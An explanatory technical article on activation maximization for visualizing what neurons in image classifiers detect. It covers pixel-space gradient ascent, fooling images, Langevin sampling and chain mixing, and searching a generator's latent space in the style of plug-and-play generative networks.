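# Activation maximization in the latent space of an image generator

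## What activation maximization is, and what it means for a search to mix

Activation maximization is a way to find out what a single unit inside a trained neural network responds to. A program starts from an arbitrary image, measures how strongly the unit responds, and changes the image in small steps to increase the response. Researchers then examine the finished image for clues to what the unit detects. Many papers call this procedure feature visualisation by optimisation. The unit under study, or target neuron, may be a neuron deep inside the network, a group of neurons that share weights, or the output for a category such as "dog". The original form of the search changes the pixels directly. A later form changes the input to a second network, an image generator, which produces the image.

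The idea of activation maximization comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that with an artificial network, researchers can do more than show images and watch, because they can compute how any image should change to excite the neuron more.

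### From pixels to an activation, and back

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score for each category. Much of the research on activation maximization used CaffeNet, a close copy of the AlexNet classifier, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Its input is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Pixel space is the space of all possible settings of those numbers.

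Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, describe what happens to the numbers. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each value in a small patch of the image by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network applies the same weights at every position, which gives a grid of responses, or channel. Later layers repeat the operation on the outputs of earlier ones, and pooling steps in between shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the last few layers every neuron draws on the whole of the layer before. A final function, the softmax, turns the raw class scores $a_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

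$$P_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_n e^{a_n}}$$

Since every step is simple arithmetic, calculus can trace the effect of any pixel on any neuron. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the neuron back to the input. One backward pass gives the rate at which the neuron's activation would change with each of the 154,587 input values. Programmers normally use backpropagation to train a network, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

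Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the target neuron when the input is the image $x$. The objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

and the search approaches it in steps of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The starting point $x_0$ is usually random noise, and the search stops when the activation passes a threshold or barely increases any more. It may stop at a local peak even if there is a higher one elsewhere.

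Without a constraint on the image, the objective may also have no maximum. When a first-layer neuron's response is positive, it computes $a(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so scaling up an image that already excites it raises its activation without limit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which gave activation maximization its name, therefore fixed the size of the input by requiring $\|x\| = \rho$. The best image for a first-layer neuron is then $\rho \, w / \|w\|$, the neuron's own weights displayed as a picture. Deeper neurons have no such formula, so their best images have to be found by search.

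### Why not just collect photographs?

An easier way to find out what excites a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. The main weakness of this method is that it can be unclear which part of a photograph the neuron responds to. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the mower or the grass matters. If an image built from scratch to excite the same neuron also contains grass, that is better evidence that the grass contributes, provided that nothing else in the procedure favours grass. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) makes the general point that optimisation can separate what causes the response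 from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

Collecting images also has practical limits. The training photographs may be unavailable, and even a large collection may lack the most informative images. Researchers must also decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. They usually look at the top nine, which may all show just one of several things that excite the neuron.

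Olah and colleagues acknowledge that photographs have one advantage. They are diverse and include images that excite the neuron only mildly, whereas optimisation generally yields a single, extreme example.

### The first images, 2009 to 2015

Erhan and colleagues studied small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each neuron, they ran the search from nine random starting images. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's response is a complicated function of the input and could easily have had many separate peaks. They welcomed the result because if a neuron has one dominant pattern and the search finds it reliably, that pattern is a fair description of the neuron. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts gave different patterns,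 which they attributed to the greater complexity of the images.

Four years later the method reached full-size photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and produced an image for each of several classes. In place of a fixed size they subtracted a penalty for large pixel values:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

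Here $S_c(I)$ is the raw score of class $c$ for the image $I$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They preferred the raw score to the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. When they tried the probability, the images were less clear. The search started from an image of zeros, and they added the average training image to the result. The pictures contained identifiable pieces of their classes, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but a single picture often combined several aspects of a class in a way no photograph would.

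*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014; presented at a conference in 2015) showed how far such images can stray from photographs. The researchers searched for images that a classifier would assign to a class with near-certainty, and hoped that the results would be recognisable. In one experiment they ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, until the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. Most of the finished images were unrecognisable to people. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images at random and keep the ones that score best, gave similar results. When the algorithm built its images from regular patterns, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 88%, about the level for real photographs. When it mutated pixels independently, the median was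 only about 22%, although it still found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The researchers called all of these fooling images.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns to divide pixel space into regions, one per class, but only has to get the borders right near real photographs. The "dog" region can extend very far beyond anything that looks like a dog, and an image in that region far from any border can get a very high score. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself is could discount such a score, but Nguyen and colleagues noted that in 2014 no model of that kind could handle images as varied as ImageNet's.

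The difficulty persists with newer classifiers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the same objective and gradient step to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a more recent design. They too warn that an unconstrained search over pixels tends to produce noisy, unnatural images, and they add constraints to suppress the noise.

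### One best image, or a representative set

Fooling images are a failure of realism. Lack of variety is a separate issue that depends on what the search is meant to produce.

A probability distribution over images assigns a weight to every possible image, very low for static and higher for things a camera might record. Some dog photographs are close-ups of a face, and others show the whole animal from the side. Olah and colleagues observe that a dog classifier should recognise both, even though they look quite different. Each composition is a mode of the distribution of dog photographs, meaning a region of high probability. Blends of the two, such as an enormous muzzle that fades into four legs, have a probability close to zero because hardly any photograph looks like that.

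Suppose that 60% of the photographs show the whole dog and 40% the face. Optimising means finding the single image with the highest value, so a perfect optimiser would return the same picture every time. That picture could be a close-up of the face even though whole dogs are more common, because a tall, narrow peak can hold less total probability than a low, broad one. Sampling means drawing images at random in proportion to their probability, so a hundred samples would contain about sixty whole dogs and forty faces.

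Erhan and colleagues tried both sampling and optimisation on the same neurons. One of their networks could generate inputs as well as process them, so they held one neuron at its "on" value and let the network generate matching examples. The samples looked like whole digits, while the optimised images looked more like parts of digits. A viewer has to work out which feature the samples share, or imagine which examples would fit an optimised pattern. They thought the optimised pattern might be the more accurate picture of one neuron's role, because many other neurons also shape each sample. They also cautioned that sampling is efficient only if the underlying chain mixes well.

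A Markov chain, or chain for short, is the standard tool for sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to draw from directly. Here it is a sequence of images in which each new image depends only on the current one and on chance. The designer chooses the random step so that, over a long enough run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. A plain gradient search instead climbs to a peak and stays there. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) showed that the search becomes an approximate sampler if every step also includes a little random noise and a pull towards natural-looking images.

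Mixing describes how quickly a chain moves between modes and its samples stop depending on where it started. Mathematicians measure it by the mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs, from any starting point, to bring its distribution close to the target distribution. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) write in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* that when mixing is slow, consecutive samples tend to belong to the same mode, and the chain needs many steps to reach another because it rarely jumps across the nearly empty space between them.

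A toy example from *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction* (2015) puts numbers on this. The chain has three states, and in the long run it spends these shares of its time in them:

$$\frac{1}{2+3\delta}, \qquad \frac{3\delta}{2+3\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{2+3\delta}$$

The first state can stand for close-ups of dogs, the third for whole dogs, and the second for blends of the two. If $\delta$ is 0.001, close-ups and whole dogs each have just under half of the total probability, and blends have about 0.15%. The chain takes around $1/\delta$, or 1,000, steps to leave either outer state, so a run of 100 steps will usually show only close-ups or only whole dogs. Each sample may be a good image of a dog, so no one could tell from a single image that half of the distribution is missing.

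### Generators and latent codes

A generator works in the opposite direction to a classifier. It takes a list of numbers, called the latent code, and produces a complete image. One common way to train it is alongside a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from photographs while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as photographs. After training, changing one number in the code can alter many pixels at once. The code is also much shorter than the image. In the main version of DGN-AM, the generator method of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, it has 4,096 numbers, less than a thirtieth of the number of pixel values in a CaffeNet input.

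Activation maximization with a generator feeds the generator's output image into the network that contains the target neuron. This network is called the condition network because it determines what the image should show. The gradient passes from the target neuron back to the image, then through the generator to the code, and the search changes only the code.

Searching a generator's latent space is done in the hope of fixing two problems with searching over pixels. Without other constraints, a pixel search drifts toward images that excite the neuron but resemble nothing real. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues also report that activation maximization often ends in the same mode from different random starts. Such agreement was reassuring for Erhan's small networks, but if a neuron responds to both close-ups of dogs and whole dogs, it means that the image shows only part of what the neuron detects.

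## Why a search over pixels mixes poorly

Nguyen and colleagues, in their paper on plug and play generative networks (PPGNs), connect both faults of a pixel search, unnatural images and a lack of variety, to terms missing from its update rule. They derive an update rule from the distribution of images that the search should produce.

### The target distribution and the three-term update

Suppose that a researcher wants to see what a classifier's "dog" output responds to. A good image has to look like something a camera could record, and the classifier has to recognise a dog in it. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the image $x$ before anyone considers the class. This distribution is the prior. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ when its input is $x$. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the two:

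$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The product is high only if both factors are high. If $y$ is the class "dog", static that fools the classifier has a high $p(y \mid x)$ but a tiny $p(x)$, while a photograph of a piano has a fairly high $p(x)$ but a $p(y \mid x)$ close to zero.

The researcher chooses the class $c$ in advance, so Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images for that class:

$$p(x \mid y=c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y=c \mid x)}{p(y=c)} \propto p(x)\,p(y=c \mid x)$$

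The denominator is the same for every image, so it has no effect on which images are more probable than others.

To draw images from this distribution, Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified form of Langevin sampling. Each step, or Langevin update, moves the image along the gradient of the log-probability and adds random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y=c) + N(0, \sigma^2)$$

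$N(0, \sigma^2)$ stands for a fresh random number for every pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient moves the image toward higher probability, and the noise moves it in a random direction. If the two are in this ratio, the steps are small and the run is long enough, the chain spends time in each region roughly in proportion to that region's probability. The full algorithm also rejects some steps, but Nguyen and colleagues leave out this check because it requires the value of $p(x)$ itself.

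The logarithm turns the product of prior and classifier into a sum, and the constant denominator has a gradient of zero. Giving each remaining part its own multiplier produces the three-term update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y=c \mid x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the search towards plausible images of any kind. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class $c$ with more confidence, and $\epsilon_3$ sets the amount of noise.

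In Langevin sampling proper, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ would both equal $\epsilon_3^2/2$. Nguyen and colleagues set the three separately because this worked better in their experiments. The price is that the chain no longer samples from the original target. If the steps are small, it samples from a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)^{\,2\epsilon_1/\epsilon_3^2}\; p(y=c \mid x)^{\,2\epsilon_2/\epsilon_3^2}$$

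A large $\epsilon_2$ therefore favours images that the classifier labels with extreme confidence, and a very small $\epsilon_3$ confines the chain to the highest peaks.

### Older methods with terms left out

Setting $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$ to $(0, 1, 0)$ leaves plain gradient ascent on the class. Assuming that every image is equally plausible gives the same update, because a flat prior has no gradient. Under that assumption, static is as plausible as a photograph, and the search tends to end on fooling images.

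The setting $(\lambda, 1, 0)$ covers methods that penalise large pixel values. Take the prior to be a Gaussian centred on the average training image, which the program has subtracted beforehand, so that $\log p(x)$ equals $-\|x\|^2/2s^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient is $-x/s^2$. With the constant factor absorbed into $\lambda$, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \frac{\partial \log p(y=c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

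Each step shrinks the image slightly towards the average and then moves it towards the class. The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used shrinks the image in the same way, although they followed the raw class score. This prior is a very weak model of photographs. It discourages extreme pixel values but contains no information about how neighbouring pixels fit together, so a typical sample from it looks like television static. Later researchers blurred the image between steps, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or shifted the image slightly. Nguyen and colleagues write all of these as a function $r(x_t)$ in place of $(1-\lambda)x_t$. Some of them, including the shifts, do not correspond to any explicit formula for $p(x)$.

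Nguyen and colleagues class all these methods as noiseless. With $\epsilon_3 = 0$ and a fixed rule, the next image depends only on the current one, so two runs from the same starting image are identical. Variety can only come from the starting point, and many starting points lead uphill to the same peak. Even when different starts reach different peaks, the share of runs that ends at each peak depends on how many starts lead to it. That share could be far from the 60% and 40% of whole dogs and close-ups among real photographs. More restarts don't guarantee that the search finds every mode, either. *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018) describes a group of Gaussians on which gradient search from many random starts seems to fail. They sit at the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, with one more in the middle.

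### Raw score, probability or log-probability

For a class output, the search can follow the gradient of three different quantities. The first is the raw score $a_c$, also known as the logit. The second is the softmax probability $P_c$, and the third is the logarithm of that probability. The last two have these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right), \qquad \frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

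The three-term update requires the classifier's log-probability, $\log P_c$, because a Langevin step follows the gradient of the logarithm of the target, and $P_c$ is the classifier's factor in that target.

The gradient of $P_c$ points in the same direction as the gradient of $\log P_c$, but its length is multiplied by $P_c$. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives the target class a probability of 0.001 at the start, the gradient of the probability is a thousand times shorter than that of its logarithm. At a probability of one in a billion, a search that follows the gradient of the probability with a fixed step size would barely move. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this explains the poor images that earlier researchers got from the softmax. Simonyan and colleagues had a different explanation, that a search can raise $P_c$ by lowering the scores of other classes. But a search on the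 log-probability can do that too, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well, which supports their explanation.

Late in the search, as $P_c$ approaches 1, the gradient of $\log P_c$ shrinks to zero. The prior and the noise then dominate, and the chain moves among images already classified as dogs. The gradient of the raw score doesn't fade in this way, so it keeps pushing towards a more extreme dog. Following the raw score means weighting images by $e^{a_c}$ instead of $P_c$, so an image with strong evidence for both "dog" and "cat" could count for as much as an image of a dog alone. This may suit a researcher who wants the single strongest stimulus, but it is a poor basis for a representative set.

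Hidden neurons don't output probabilities, so researchers have to construct them. When Nguyen and colleagues later generated images for hidden neurons, they computed a softmax over all the channels at the neuron's position in the grid and discarded samples that scored below 0.97.

### Why modes hold on to a chain

With all three terms in place, the chain should, in theory, visit every mode in proportion to its weight. How long this takes depends on the shape of the target, and a large number of dimensions doesn't necessarily slow it down. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Strasman, 2026) gives the standard result for a distribution with a single, well-rounded peak. If the log-probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction, a Langevin process with infinitely small steps approaches the target at the rate $e^{-\alpha t}$, where $t$ is the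 running time. This rate does not depend on the number of dimensions.

Plausible images lie near thin regions of pixel space, within which an image can change in comparatively few directions. Shifting the camera or dimming the light produces another photograph, but changing every pixel at random produces a noisy picture that no camera would normally record. Bengio and colleagues work from the hypothesis that different classes occupy different thin regions, with almost nothing in between. They illustrate the gaps with photographic negatives, in which a dark object on a light background becomes a light object on a dark one. A chain in pixel space could get from a picture to its negative only by flipping nearly all the pixels together or by passing through a long series of improbable images.

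They also point out that a poor image model spreads probability widely, including over the gaps, so its samples are blurred but the chain moves easily. A better model concentrates probability near real images, which leaves the gaps emptier. Improving the prior in the $\epsilon_1$ term may therefore improve each image but slow movement between modes.

A chain inside one mode also gets no information about the size of the others. If two modes do not overlap and have weights $w$ and $1-w$, the log-probability within the first is $\log w + \log p_1(x)$, and the constant $\log w$ vanishes from the gradient. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, tested this in two dimensions. They placed one fifth of the probability around the point (−5, −5) and four fifths around (5, 5), and Langevin sampling with the exact gradient produced samples in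 the wrong proportions.

### An illustration with two Gaussians

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an image consists of $d$ values and the target has two equally weighted modes. Each mode is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, one centred at +0.5 in every coordinate and the other at −0.5. The two modes overlap so much in any single coordinate that its value is only weak evidence of which mode an image belongs to.

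The point midway between the centres is zero in every coordinate, at a squared distance of $d/4$ from each. The density of a unit Gaussian falls by a factor of $e^{-r^2/2}$ at distance $r$ from its centre, so at the midpoint both Gaussians have fallen by $e^{-d/8}$. At either centre, the other Gaussian has fallen by $e^{-d/2}$. The density midway, relative to a peak, is therefore approximately

$$\frac{2e^{-d/8}}{1 + e^{-d/2}}$$

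In 10 dimensions this is about 0.57, a shallow dip that a chain crosses easily. In 100 dimensions it is about 7 in a million. In the 154,587 dimensions of a CaffeNet input, it is about $10^{-8392}$.

To move from one mode to the other, a chain has to cross the flat boundary halfway between them. It doesn't have to pass through the exact midpoint, and in many dimensions it will rarely be near either centre. But the density summed over the boundary is lower than the density summed over a parallel slice through one of the centres by the same factor that separates the midpoint from that centre, so going around the midpoint doesn't help. Each Langevin step is local, and until the chain crosses the boundary, the gradient points back towards the mode it started from.

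The barrier is this high because every coordinate has to change. If the two centres differed in only 100 coordinates, the ratio would be 7 in a million, however many other pixels the image had. Unlike in this example, neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, so $10^{-8392}$ is not an estimate for any actual pair of images.

Song and Ermon (2020), in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, derived a related bound for real images. They put a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$ around every training image, picked a point from the Gaussian around image $i$, and calculated how much the Gaussian around image $j$ contributes to the gradient there. On average its share is at most

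$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the squared distance is $d$ and $\sigma$ is 1, the exponent is $d/8$, as in the illustration. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, the median distance between two images is about 18 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that distance, with $\sigma = 1$, the share is below $10^{-17}$, so a chain near one image is practically unaffected by the other.

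A chain can also get stuck in a large region of low probability density. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics*, studied distributions with narrow modes inside a broad, thin background. Outside the modes, the background dominates the gradient, so the chain can find the modes only by chance. They proved that for a range of such mixtures, a chain starting in the background is unlikely to find any narrow mode unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension. In their 100-dimensional test, two narrow modes held 80% of the probability, but plain Langevin sampling with the exact gradient found neither in a million steps. When they split the 100 coordinates into groups of ten and sampled the groups one after another, the chain found both within 1,000 steps. Groups of 50 did little better than the plain method. The sampler had access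 to the true distribution in every case, so the failure came from moving many coordinates at once, not from a faulty model.

### The PPGN-x experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tried the three-term update on pixels in a version that they call PPGN-x. For the prior they trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a noisy image and returns a cleaner one, $R(x)$. The correction $R(x) - x$ approximates the gradient of $\log p(x)$ up to a constant factor, so it can stand in for the $\epsilon_1$ term:

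$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \left(R(x_t) - x_t\right) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y=c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

Their autoencoder was small. It encoded an image only as far as AlexNet's first convolutional layer and decoded it through three more layers. They trained it on unlabelled ImageNet photographs for 25,000 batches of 64 images. After trying several noise levels, they settled on a standard deviation of 25.6. They describe this as 20% of the pixel range, although it is 10% of the usual scale from 0 to 255.

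For sampling they set $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$ to $(1, 10^5, 25.6)$. The first and last values match the noise level in training, and they picked $\epsilon_2$ by hand for the best samples. With $\epsilon_1 = 1$, each step in effect replaces the image with its denoised version, then adds the class gradient and new noise. They show chains for two classes, "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird), some starting from a real photograph and others from a random image. The images grew blurry as the chains ran. The chains also mixed slowly, changing only slightly over hundreds of steps.

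The blur is fairly good evidence that this autoencoder was a poor model of photographs. It went no deeper than AlexNet's first layer, so it worked on small patches. It could clean up textures but could hold little information about how the parts of a building or bird fit together. It also had little training. The generator Nguyen and colleagues used in other versions of the method trained for a million batches, 40 times as many.

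The chain's slowness is harder to explain. According to Bengio and colleagues, a blurry model should mix easily because it leaves a good deal of probability in the gaps. PPGN-x was both blurry and slow, so empty gaps in the prior may not be the whole explanation. The class term may also have slowed the chain. By the small-step formula above, these settings correspond to a target of roughly $p(x)^2\,p(y=c \mid x)^{305}$, once the constant factor in the denoising correction is included. The steps in PPGN-x are far from small, so this is only a rough guide, but an exponent that large would keep the chain close to images that the classifier labels with near-certainty.

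The experiment also leaves open how much of the trouble comes from pixel space itself. Nguyen and colleagues judged the chains by eye rather than measuring mixing, which Bengio and colleagues had done by counting how many classes a chain visited. A fairer test would keep the search in pixel space and improve the prior. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a stronger denoiser, built from a separately trained encoder and generator, and report that it did better than PPGN-x but worse than the corresponding search over latent codes. That supports their preference for codes, but they published no images or numbers for it, and "better" could refer to sharpness, mixing or both.

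Even an ideal denoiser would not guide the chain across a gap between modes. Bengio (2013) notes in *Deep Learning of Representations* that a denoising autoencoder's correction is small at the low points of the density as well as at the peaks. The correction estimates a slope, which is zero in both places. On either side of a low point, the correction leads back to the nearer mode.

### Pixel-space samplers with many noise levels

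Later image models that sample pixels with the same kind of update had similar trouble. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) mentions earlier studies in which Langevin sampling had difficulty exploring the modes unless it ran for a very large number of steps. The paper's remedy is to start with extra randomness and gradually reduce it.

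Song and Ermon's 2019 method is built on a similar idea. Adding noise to every image in a dataset widens each mode and fills the gaps. Strasman works this out for two points at a distance of $2a$, each blurred with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When the noise is small, the barrier between them, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the density at a peak and the density midway, is approximately

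$$\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log 2$$

Ten times as much noise makes the main term a hundred times smaller. In the illustration with 154,587 dimensions, the two peaks merge into one once the added noise reaches a standard deviation of about 197, half the distance between the centres. An image with that much noise looks like pure static, but a chain can move freely from one side to the other.

Samples from such a noisy distribution are not clean images, so Song and Ermon trained one network to estimate the gradient at ten noise levels, from 1 down to 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each image begins as random noise. The sampler takes 100 Langevin steps at the highest level, then 100 at each lower level, starting each time from the previous result. In the two-dimensional test, a schedule of this kind recovered the correct proportions of one fifth and four fifths. On real images,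 the sampler produced nothing recognisable when it used only the lowest level. PPGN-x also used a single noise level, about 0.1 on the same scale.

The highest noise level has to be large enough to connect the modes. In their 2020 paper, Song and Ermon recommend matching it to the greatest distance between any two training images, which is about 50 for CIFAR-10. They tested this on a mixture of narrow Gaussians centered on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which they could compute the gradient exactly. The average distance between samples was 10.12 when the schedule started at a noise level of 1 and 18.65 when it started at 50, close to the 17.78 between the images themselves.

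Cheng and colleagues turned a random half of the images in datasets of handwritten digits and clothing into photographic negatives. With a maximum noise level of 1, the sampler tended to stay with whichever version it started from, even in runs of 100,000 steps. With a maximum of 50, it produced both. *Diffusion-Based Representation Learning* (2021) argues that a maximum as high as 50 is wasteful, because a chain doesn't need a direct route between every pair of modes.

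An experiment on faces in *Fast Mixing of Multi-Scale Langevin Dynamics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2020) suggests what each noise level controls. It started from a low-resolution face enlarged to a higher resolution. Sampling with only the three lowest noise levels sharpened the picture. Sampling with nine levels, starting from the second highest, changed the person's identity but kept the pose and facial expression. The paper also cites the ease of moving to a higher resolution as evidence that mixing time is determined by the geometry of the set of images, not the number of pixels. This agrees with the illustration, where the barrier depends on how many coordinates have to change. The evidence is indirect, though, because it is mainly image quality at the end of a run.

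Strasman explains that when Langevin steps are run at decreasing noise levels, the chain only drifts towards balance with the current distribution at each level, and if it has not mixed when the level drops, the error carries over to the next. Diffusion models instead treat the addition of noise as a gradual process and run that process in reverse. If the process only adds noise, the correct reverse step moves twice as far along the gradient as a Langevin step with the same amount of noise. Half of this movement keeps the image in balance with the current distribution, and the other half carries it to where the next, slightly cleaner distribution has its probability. With exact gradients and very small steps, the images then have the right distribution at every level, and the chain does not need time to mix.

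These samplers operate on pixels and still produce varied images, so a large number of pixels does not by itself rule out variety. Each run starts from fresh noise, settles the image's broad composition while the noise is still high, and then adds detail within one mode. Because runs are independent, no chain has to cross the gaps between clean images, for example by moving from a finished close-up of a dog to a finished picture of the whole animal. If the sampler kept running at the lowest noise level, it would be as stuck as before. Using such a model for activation maximization, as guided diffusion does, also requires a useful gradient from the target neuron while the image is still mostly noise.

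## Rewriting the image distribution through a latent code

Nguyen and colleagues kept a single chain rather than starting every image from fresh noise, and moved the chain from pixel space to the space of a generator's input codes. This changes all three terms of the update: the prior, the gradient from the classifier and the noise.

### From images to codes

Suppose that an image arises in two stages. Chance first picks a code $h$ from a distribution $p(h)$, and then an image from a distribution $p(x \mid h)$ that depends on the code. The probability of an image is the total over all the codes that could have led to it:

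$$p(x) = \int p(h)\,p(x \mid h)\,dh$$

The classifier's only input is the image, so the code, image and class together have the probability

$$p(h, x, y) = p(h)\,p(x \mid h)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Most generators involve no chance of their own, and the same code always gives the same image $G(h)$. All the probability in $p(x \mid h)$ then sits on that one image, and $x$ drops out of the formula. For a chosen class $c$, Bayes' rule gives the latent posterior:

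$$p(h \mid y=c) \propto p(h)\,p(y=c \mid G(h))$$

The target distribution over codes has the same form as the one in pixel space, a prior multiplied by the classifier's probability.

The purpose is still to obtain images. Let $p_G$ stand for the distribution of the images that the generator makes from codes drawn from $p(h)$. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, explain the standard name for such a distribution, a pushforward: it is what results from drawing a random input and applying a fixed transformation to it. Now draw codes from the latent posterior instead. For any set $A$ of images, the chance that the generated image belongs to $A$ is

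$$\frac{\int \mathbf{1}[G(h) \in A]\;p(h)\,p(y=c \mid G(h))\,dh}{\int p(h)\,p(y=c \mid G(h))\,dh} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[\mathbf{1}[x \in A]\;p(y=c \mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[p(y=c \mid x)\big]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because every quantity being averaged depends on the code only through its image. The right-hand side is the generator's own image distribution, with each image weighted by the classifier's probability for class $c$. Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*, prove the result in general form. The generator does not have to be invertible or even smooth, and nobody has to calculate $p_G$. Discriminator driven latent sampling, a later method, uses the same result with a different weighting factor.

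The weighting can change the mix of images within a class. Suppose 60% of a generator's dog pictures show the whole animal and 40% are close-ups, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for whole animals and 0.9 for close-ups. Multiplying each share by its probability gives 0.36 in both cases, so samples from the latent posterior contain as many close-ups as whole dogs.

If codes from $p(h)$ are easy to draw, the latent posterior can be sampled without a Markov chain, by drawing a code, generating the image and keeping it with probability $p(y=c \mid G(h))$. The kept images are independent, so there is no mixing problem. With 1,000 equally common classes, this method keeps about one image in 1,000, which may be practical, but it is impractical for a neuron that responds strongly to only one generated image in a billion.

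### What the change of variable leaves out

An image that no code produces has probability zero, however the classifier responds to it. A smooth generator with 4,096 inputs can cover at most a 4,096-dimensional surface in the 154,587-dimensional space of CaffeNet inputs, so it cannot produce nearly all possible images. Most of these look like random noise, but the generator may also miss some kinds of real photograph, and reweighting the images it does produce cannot add them.

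Because the surface has no volume, the posterior over images has no ordinary density, as *Bayesian Imaging With Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ that the pixel-space update requires therefore does not exist, but the update over codes requires only the gradient of $\log p(h)$.

The most probable code also need not give the most probable image. This is easiest to see with a toy generator that turns one number into one number, $G(z) = e^z$, where $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The most probable code is $z = 0$, which gives $x = 1$. But the density of $x$ is highest at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, where it is 0.66 compared with 0.40 at $x = 1$. The generator squeezes negative codes together and spreads positive ones apart. For an invertible generator with as many outputs as inputs, the general rule is

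$$p_G(G(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{|\det J(z)|}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, and its determinant measures how much the generator expands volume around $z$.

The way the generator stretches the space affects optimisation but not sampling. Codes sampled from the correct distribution give correctly distributed images however the space is stretched. But a search for the single best code returns an image that depends partly on how the generator's designers laid out the codes, so another generator with exactly the same image distribution could give a different answer.

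### What the generator does to a gradient step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the pixels. In pixel space, a step of size $\epsilon$ changes the image by $\epsilon g$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$, where $J$ now has 154,587 rows and 4,096 columns. A step along that gradient changes the code by $\epsilon J^\top g$, and for small steps a change in the code changes the image by $J$ times as much. The image therefore moves by about

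$$\Delta x \approx \epsilon\, J J^\top g$$

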